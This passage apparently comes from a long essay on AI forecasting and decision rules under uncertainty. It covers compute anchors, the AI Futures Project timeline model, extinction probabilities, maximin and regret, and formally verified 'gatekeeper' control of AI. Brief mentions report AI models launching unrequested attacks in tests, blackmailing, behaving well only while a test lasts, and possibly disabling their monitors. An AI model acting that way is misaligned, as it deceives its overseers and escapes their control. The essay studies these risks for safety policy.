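2. They run the scenarios on every earlier model and publish a predicted rate for the next one, with a range.
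3. When the model comes out, they run the scenarios again and compare their prediction with the simple guess that the rate will stay the same.
4. They repeat this for several generations and count how often they beat the simple guess.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers register planned analyses in advance and collaborate with researchers who disagree with them. Both practices would suit this procedure well. Researchers can rehearse it without waiting for a new release by setting aside the largest existing model and trying to predict its behavior from the smaller ones.

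Existing results suggest that the simple guess does badly. AISI measured unrequested attacks in 6.3 percent of Sol's runs, and the rate for Astra, the next model from the same company, was more than four times as high. The rate of blackmail by Claude models fell after Anthropic worked on it. Predicting well would therefore require knowing something about how the developer had changed its training, which outsiders often don't know.

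Successful predictions would justify more confidence in the next prediction of the same size, though Hume's doubt about induction would remain. They would help least with the first model that can do something none of its predecessors could, such as disabling the software that monitors it.

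## Combining the inputs in a quantitative forecast

An official planning for the next twenty years may want a date for advanced AI, or a probability that it will end in disaster. Predicting the next AI model from its predecessors provides neither, so forecasters combine trends, limits and theories in a mathematical model. People choose the inputs, and the support for each may be a proof, a physical fact, a measurement on AI, a comparison with another case, or the forecaster's judgment. We can label each input with its support, then remove those that rest on comparisons and see whether the model still produces a number.

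### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that used human biology to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation went into producing human intelligence. This can mean what one brain does in a lifetime of learning, or everything that evolution did to produce the brain.
2. Assume that training an equally capable AI takes about as much.
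3. Find the year in which developers will have that much computation.

Cotra converted expected improvements in algorithms into the extra computation they would be worth, and called the total "effective compute". According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), her median was 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Earlier forecasters had compared computers' operations per second with the brain's. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999.

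The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Colossus 2, the data center in Tennessee, could do that many in about 15 minutes. Nobody can train an advanced AI in 15 minutes, so a forecaster who uses this anchor must assume that AI learns less efficiently than a child and estimate by how much. The evolutionary anchor requires far more computation because it counts the lives of all our ancestors.

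| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Computation done by a brain, a lifetime or evolution | Measurements of living things, and judgment about what counts as an operation |
| The claim that AI needs about as much | Comparison with another case |
| Growth in developers' computing power | Measurement on AI, extended by judgment |
| Improvement in algorithms | Measurement on AI, extended by judgment |
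| Weight on each anchor | Judgment |

None of the inputs is certain, and the estimate of the brain's computation looks like the weakest. If that estimate is 100 times too low, the forecast moves later by the time developers need to increase their computation another 100-fold. That takes log 100 / log *g* years if computation grows *g*-fold each year. The growth rates below come from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

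| Yearly growth | Delay from a hundredfold error |
|---|---|
| 13-fold (2.6-fold in computing power and 5-fold in software efficiency, at the 2026 pace) | 1.8 years |
| 2.6-fold (computing power alone, until 2029) | 4.8 years |
| 2-fold (computing power alone, in 2030) | 6.6 years |
| 1.25-fold (computing power alone, in 2058) | 20.6 years |

An error that sounds enormous shifts the forecast date by less than five years while growth is fast, but it could shift the date by decades if growth slows before developers reach the target. The choice of anchor matters more, because two anchors that differ by a factor of a million give dates 14 years apart even at 2.6-fold annual growth.

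Newer measurements can also change the forecast date while the comparison with the brain stays the same. Davidson's later model uses the same anchors and adds the effect of AI on AI research. It gave 2040 with his original settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

Without the brain as a reference point, we still know roughly how fast effective compute is growing, but not how much is enough, so the model gives no date. The AI Futures Project defends the method by citing its "surprisingly good track record", since the old predictions look better today than those of most contemporaries. But only one of the predicted dates has passed, Moravec's 2010, and it was wrong.

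### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on AI's track record instead of the human brain. Its model first forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It then forecasts when AI will match the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that does so is a "superhuman AI researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers.

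The original version extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length that an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more routes, based on company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the uplift route, a simple version of which needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

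The present uplift is uncertain, and the date depends on it:

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower figure from a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Upper figure from the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees | September 2027 |

METR thinks its own figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the help they get. Epoch AI has tried to measure uplift by asking language models how long contributors' work on one software project would have taken an engineer without AI. It says its results are not causal evidence, because nobody observed an engineer doing the same work unaided. The uplift of 2 therefore depends on judgment about which measurements to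 believe, as well as on the measurements themselves.

A reader of the August post objected to its use of a 20-fold speed-up, because making human programmers faster, by any amount, doesn't show that a company could do without them. Amdahl's law supports the objection, since the speed-up would be 20-fold if AI did 95 percent of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 5 percent. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Its curve for the automated share of tasks has an upper limit of 105 percent, which lets the share reach 100 percent. METR's note calls the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary.

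| Input to the full model | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Time horizon now, and its doubling time | Measurement on AI |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgment |
| Whether each doubling is easier than the last | Theoretical argument and judgment |
| Coding uplift now, and its growth | Studies and surveys of AI users, weighed by judgment |
| Revenue gained per point on Epoch's index | Measurement on AI companies |
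| Revenue of a company with an automated coder | Judgment |
| Future computing power and staff | Current growth, extended by judgment |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Measurement on AI, extended by judgment |
| Elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power | Judgment |

Some of these judgments affect the forecast more than the measurements do. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon, at 80 percent success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the December 2025 version, assuming that every doubling takes equally long, instead of getting easier, delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. METR's note found that this assumption alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The argument for easier doublings is that AI will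 eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. That may be right, but it doesn't establish when doublings will start getting easier.

The model contains very few comparisons with cases outside AI, so someone who accepts moderate rejection can use most of it and still get a date. But a judgment can rest on an unstated comparison. A forecaster who thinks a one-year horizon is enough may be picturing an employee whom a manager can leave alone with a year-long project. The AI Futures Project also justifies extending METR's trend for several years by citing a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. People may believe this rule because of how other trends ended. It also follows from Laplace's rule of succession. If a trend has survived seven years, the chance that it survives seven more is 8/15, or just over half.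 Derived this way, the rule needs no precedent, but it has all the problems of an ignorance prior, including the choice of what to count as a trial.

All three routes gave similar dates in August, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed the inputs for each route. In the same post, the AI Futures Project admitted they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Their overall forecasts also differed. Kokotajlo gave an even chance of an automated coder by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030, all assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

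METR built its own model to depend less on such choices. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons, and its median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. The date goes past 2036 only if software gets much harder to improve and extra capability also turns into automation slowly. This robustness is reassuring, but METR calls its inputs "basically educated guesses" and doubts that anyone can check the model against the past, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

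### A failed prediction in November 2026

Three months after the August update, the AI Futures Project could check its model against new evidence. After investigating Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

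The forecasters responded to METR's estimate by keeping only the simulated futures that matched it. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and all the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 unless companies slow down. Filtering is legitimate if the model is right, but the forecasters had thought the remaining futures very improbable, and a surprise of this size is also a reason to doubt the model. They looked for explanations of the error and reached no strong conclusions.

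The new input rests on evidence that Anthropic withheld, and it is also imprecise. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told readers AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". The 80 percent figure, which did most to change the forecast, was METR's guess about partly secret measurements.

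Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but objects to how the forecasters used it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. METR studied only AI research. Extending AI's abilities from there to medicine or law may require data that nobody can collect quickly, and a faster pace at Anthropic is not evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

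Comparing events with a written scenario gives another date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The percentages come from measurements of AI progress, but the order and spacing of later events are still as the writers imagined them.

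### Models that put the analogies in the open

Some modelers deliberately include historical comparisons and show readers how much each one contributes. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project diagrammed the disputes about AI risk, with every claim as a node that affects others. One module uses arguments from human evolution, human culture, the human brain, machine learning and the history of AI to estimate, among other things, whether further gains in intelligence will be easy once AI reaches the human level.

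The module treats each argument as evidence of limited relevance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start with even odds that further gains are easy, and that each of the five areas yields an observation 1.5 times as likely if gains are easy as if they are hard. The odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. The multiplication assumes that the five observations are independent once we know whether gains are easy, which is doubtful because two of them, from evolution and the brain, concern the same organ.

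Rejecting a comparison means changing its 1.5 to 1. If we do this for evolution, culture and the brain, the two areas about AI remain and the probability falls to 69 percent. Under strict rejection we change all five and get back the 50 percent we started with, which is only an ignorance prior.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. His estimate of the chance by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. The table gives his figures for several classes over fifty years.

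| Reference class | Highest estimate of extinction | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Animal species, after a much more intelligent species appeared | 67% | 6.7% |
| Humanity, after an invention that seemed threatening | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Humanity, from known threats such as asteroids | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Humanity, from AI systems like those of 2023 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Freitas-Groff gives reasons for and against each class, and points out that we should worry more about AI the more we rely on what humans did to other animals. He says he chose and weighted the cases by intuition. The row on inventions shows how much this can matter. No invention has caused human extinction, so he had to start from a prior. His prior gives the next invention a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing extinction after *n* harmless ones. That is about 6 percent if we count 7 threatening inventions in history and 0.6 percent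 if we count 81, which are roughly the ends of his range.

Someone who rejects precedents can keep only the last row. Freitas-Groff got its number by extrapolating from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people, and he called the fit tenuous and poor. Those incidents involved systems too weak to cause extinction, so they are a bad guide to systems that might be able to.

### Whether a probability of extinction can be justified

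The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such number should guide policy. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers the three ways a forecaster could try to convince a skeptic.

Forecasters make an *inductive* estimate by counting past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no usable reference class, since we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Yudkowsky, who fears AI far more than they do, also denies that past cases can support an outside view.

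A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory. Although nobody has seen a large asteroid hit Earth, astronomers can estimate the risk because physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts based on how much computation the brain does as an attempt at one, but they consider the assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Even a correct date for advanced AI would leave open whether people lose control of it.

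Critics have called subjective estimates of AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.38 percent.

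We can't use forecasters' past success to decide whose estimates of rare risks to believe, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimating such risks, though they can heavily penalize underestimating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other forecaster scores higher under a commonly used scoring rule. Someone who put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent could therefore have an excellent record.

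Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible" and claim that restricting AI could increase the danger, and she asks by how much. Such words mean different things to different readers. Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers disagreed about whether it would, while the combined Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 70 percent on February 11.

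The Ukraine example is good evidence that people can forecast an unusual event, but that question was settled within weeks, and forecasters could draw on earlier wars and troop movements. The example also doesn't address the complaint that a government needs a justification it can explain before it imposes burdens on people who disagree. Hickman's argument is stronger as a defense of stating one's beliefs precisely, which doesn't require claiming any authority for them.

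Precise estimates also let us catch some mistakes without new evidence. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent. The chance of the attack followed by extinction is 1 percent times one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, and the total risk of extinction can't be lower than that. The error in Hickman's example is accidental, and nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

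This correction uses only the rules of probability, so it passes even strict rejection, but it only requires a person's estimates to be consistent with one another. Hickman contrasts this person with someone who puts extinction at 10 percent, thinks the attack is 80 percent likely, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10.2 percent if it happened. Both people's estimates are consistent once the first person changes one in a million to one in 100,000, but their estimates of extinction still differ by a factor of 10,000.

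## Choosing for the worst case when no forecast is trusted

An official who trusts none of the forecasts still has to decide what AI companies may do. Decision theorists have developed rules for such cases that compare how badly each option could turn out and use few or no probabilities.

Suppose a government can let companies build advanced AI as fast as they like, let them build it under limits, or halt development. AI will turn out to be either benign or hazardous, and nobody knows which. The payoffs in this table are illustrative.

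| Option | AI is benign | AI is hazardous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Build under limits | 6 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst payoff. Here that is halting. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and suggested in 1951 that we look at regret instead. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff of option *c* in state *s*, the regret of *c* in that state is

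(the highest payoff any option has in *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

Halting has a regret of 10 if AI is benign, because building fast would have yielded 10. Building under limits has a regret of 4 if AI is benign and 8 if it is hazardous. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is building under limits. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases, such as when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state.

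Neither rule uses probabilities. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), this is one reason infrastructure planners like minimax regret, which some of them call "Least Worst Regret".

Maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, not their size. It would still pick halting if the loss from a hazardous AI under limits were only 0.01, although halting gives up 6 if AI is benign. Minimax regret does use the sizes, but, oddly, its choice between two options can depend on a third option that it rejects. If building fast turns out to be technically impossible and we delete the first row, the largest regret becomes 8 for limits and 6 for halting, so the rule switches from limits to halting.

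Maxmin expected utility is a compromise for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single one. Let *p* be the chance that AI is hazardous. The expected payoff is 10 − 110*p* for building fast, 6 − 14*p* for limits and 0 for halting. The rule scores each option at the probability in the range that is worst for it, then picks the option with the highest score. If *p* is between 1 and 30 percent, the options score −23, 1.8 and 0, so the rule picks limits. If *p* could be as high as 60 percent, they score −56, −2.4 and 0, so the rule picks halting. With a range from 0 to 100 percent, the rule is the same as maximin.

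One can also calculate regret over a range of probabilities, as *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) does. For probabilities from 1 to 60 percent, the largest expected regret is about 3 for limits and 8.9 for halting. Minimizing the largest expected regret therefore means choosing limits, whereas maximizing the minimum expected utility means halting.

The table also shows that choosing a policy may require much less precision than making a forecast. If *p* were known, building fast would be best below about 4 percent, halting above about 43 percent, and limits in between. Two advisers who put the chance at 5 and 40 percent could therefore recommend the same policy. With an ignorance prior of 1/2, halting would beat limits by only 1 point.

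### A rival who builds anyway

Now suppose the government realizes that a rival country might build advanced AI whatever it does. It adds a state to the table.

| Option | Benign | Hazardous | Rival builds anyway | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 10 | −100 | −20 | −100 | 100 |
| Build under limits | 6 | −8 | −30 | −30 | 10 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 80 |

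Maximin now picks limits too, though nobody has learned anything new about whether AI is dangerous. It also can't choose between building fast and halting because their worst payoffs are the same, and maximin is indifferent between such options, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing their second-worst payoffs, and it ranks halting higher because its payoff is 0, compared with −20 for building fast.

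Someone who wants AI built fast can add another state, in which a government sets up a permanent dictatorship using the powers it needs to restrict AI. If the payoffs in that state are 10 for building fast, −120 for limits and −150 for halting, both maximin and minimax regret pick building fast. Anyone can make either rule pick any option by adding a state with suitable payoffs.

The rules therefore don't settle the hardest question, which is what states belong on the list. We can ask what supports each state, as we would for any other premise. The incentives described in race models give some support for including the rival. If people include the dictatorship only because of what certain governments did in the past, they are relying on a hidden analogy, and anyone who rejects precedents needs another reason to keep that state on the list.

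### Missing data and realistic lists

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the choice of this list of states as a matter of intelligence. They ask whether AI is on the way to outperforming humans at decisions with missing data. In their view, an intelligent decision-maker specifies a realistic set of states. Choosing too small a set expresses what Manski calls "incredible certitude". For example, if we list only the benign state, building fast beats every other option. Choosing too large a set means ignoring credible information, which they call nihilism.

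Dominitz and Manski illustrate the problem with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached responded, and 54.4 percent of those supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Polling more people wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond are like similar people who do, which reduces the range to a single figure, but Dominitz and Manski don't find that assumption credible.

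They prefer to assume a limit on how far Trump's support differed between people who responded and people who didn't. If the difference was at most 5 points, his true support was between about 49.5 and 59.3 percent. A narrower limit gives a more useful answer but is harder to believe, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current machine learning will do better than people here, because its practitioners mostly assume that missing data resemble the data they have. They accept that some future AI might find an approach no human can imagine.

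They don't use their method to predict what a superintelligent AI would do, but the same arithmetic applies. The models we have tested are like the people who answered the poll, and future models are like those who didn't. Suppose current models misbehave in 6 percent of tests. If we assume later models will behave the same, the estimate for them is also 6 percent. If we assume nothing, their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If we assume it differs by at most 10 points, the range is 0 to 16 percent. The formula for averages holds whether or not AI resembles voters, but the last range depends on the 10-point limit. In AISI's tests, the rate of unrequested attacks rose by about 23 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so this limit would have failed within one generation.

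### Attackers who know the system

Cryptographers make the list in a more disciplined way. They specify what an attacker knows and can do, then try to protect the system against everyone who fits the description, rather than imagining particular attackers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system".

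Shannon proved that one cipher is secure against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a single bit, 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". They have already agreed on a secret key by tossing a coin. She sends the bit unchanged if the key is 0 and flipped if the key is 1. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that Alice meant either "yes" with a key of 0 or "no" with a key of 1, and both keys were equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about her answer, however clever they are. A longer message needs one fresh coin toss for each bit.

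We can apply this conclusion to a superintelligent eavesdropper without comparing it to anything. But the conclusion depends on the key being random and secret, and on Alice and Bob never reusing it. An AI that persuaded Bob to reveal the key could read the messages without breaking the cipher.

Most encryption uses shorter keys that people can reuse, and its security is less certain. A common key length is 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ keys. A conventional computer that erased only one bit per guess, running at Landauer's limit on the power supply of Colossus 2, would need about 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no faster method than trying every key. Cryptographers trust these ciphers largely because skilled people have tried to break them for decades and failed, and that precedent comes from human attackers.

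### Proving that a program is safe

Formal verification applies worst-case reasoning to whole programs. It proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. The proof holds only when its assumptions do. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported a bug in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item. The program calculated the middle position by adding two positions and halving the sum. Jon Bentley's textbook had proved his version correct, but in a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could be too large for the computer to store. The proof had in effect assumed numbers of unlimited size. Bloch's own version had contained the same mistake for about nine years.

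Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this approach for AI. A system would need three components besides the AI itself:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

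Nothing the AI produces would take effect until the verifier approved it. The AI could remain as hard to understand as current models.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't provide enough assurance. They give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing help. This is weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 percent chance of the same record. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, although other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. And an AI that recognized a test could behave well only while the test lasted.

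The world model can contain a set of possible behaviors for each person instead of an exact prediction. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under all of them, which is the same kind of reasoning as maximin. When the model allows several probability distributions, the reasoning resembles maxmin expected utility.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proof of safety over *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

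(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, the chance of making no errors is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. One proposal is therefore to approve an AI for a limited time and return it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

They also use precedents. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Their case for proofs still holds without the bridge example, because testers can try only some inputs. But their case that advanced AI is dangerous relies partly on humanity's dominance over other species, so it has the same weakness as the chimpanzee argument.

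### Objections to the proposal

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This proved that certain bugs were absent, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

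Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. He argues that we would have to simulate the whole body for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether their machine was the one the proof described.

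He also points out that no drone or DNA machine comes with such a proof today. This argument from precedent is weaker, since AI may make proofs much easier to produce. A commenter on his post thought he had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a body.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

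*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be true without being exact. If a model only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, that is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. The post also describes a design in which a simpler, trusted backup can take over from an advanced AI. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, not that everything the AI will ever do is safe, so the world model has to be right for a shorter period.

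Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to people who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that many frightening scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could also succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, which takes much less foresight. A verifier has to know in advance that nothing will go badly wrong, which may require a better model than the AI needs.

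### How the British program changed

Dalrymple went on to direct a £59 million program based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He wanted to show that powerful AI could be useful behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that companies should deploy it only that way.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he dropped a plan to fund a team that would train specialized AI for this work because the latest models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the program's web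 page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress also refuted the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Worst-case reasoning is much easier here than in human health or politics. An ordinary internet packet contains at most 1,500 bytes, so the number of possible packets is finite and a proof can cover all of them. ARIA has also offered to fund teams that attack the verified systems, which is a sensible way to look for unstated assumptions in the proofs.

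Ammann expects AI agents to produce most of the proofs. People will then mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions, because the reliability of the rest of the system depends on them.

### Hidden inputs

Some of those assumptions come from past cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate software from one programming language to another, with a proof that the new version has no security holes of specified kinds. The world model would include a threat model, a description of what an attacker can and can't do. Security engineers usually learn this from earlier attacks. For instance, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change data in neighboring rows. A proof written before anyone had noticed this would have relied on memory keeping what a program stores there. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through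 the physical properties of the hardware.

The DNA machine that is blocked from making certain pathogens has the same weakness. Its list contains only known pathogens, and an advanced AI might design one that isn't on it. A threat model that defines attackers by their abilities, such as "anyone who can perform fewer than 10³⁰ operations", depends less on known attackers, but someone still has to think of every kind of access an attacker might have.

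The payoffs in a decision table may also come from past disasters. In the table with a rival, the −100 for halting may reflect what happened to countries whose neighbors had better weapons. If we ignore those cases and have no other reason to expect a loss worse than 30, maximin goes back to halting. Lowering the payoff for building a hazardous AI fast from −100 to −1,000,000 does not affect the choice in either table under maximin or minimax regret. These rules depend more on how well limits would work and how much a rival could do than on how bad a catastrophe would be, which people argue about a great deal.

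Minimax regret can also be used when we don't know the exact payoffs. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a version that considers every plausible set of payoffs. In the first table, suppose the loss from a hazardous AI under limits could be anywhere from 2 to 15. The largest possible regret is then 15 for limits and still 10 for halting, so the rule picks halting.

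Someone who distrusts all these inputs can broaden the worst case, but then no option may pass. If we assume a hazardous AI could do anything physics allows, limits might fail completely, and their worst payoff becomes −100. If the list also includes a rival, all three options have a worst payoff of −100, and maximin can't choose between them.

Verifiers face the same difficulty with people. For any message, even a weather report, there is some conceivable person who might react by hurting somebody. If the world model includes every conceivable reaction, no chatbot can be allowed to answer. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both certain to cover reality and narrow enough to prove something useful. Another, on the Alignment Forum copy, asked how one would build such a model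 of human psychology. To prove that fewer than 100 percent of readers will be harmed, a verifier would need assumptions about how people react, and these would have to come from observing people.
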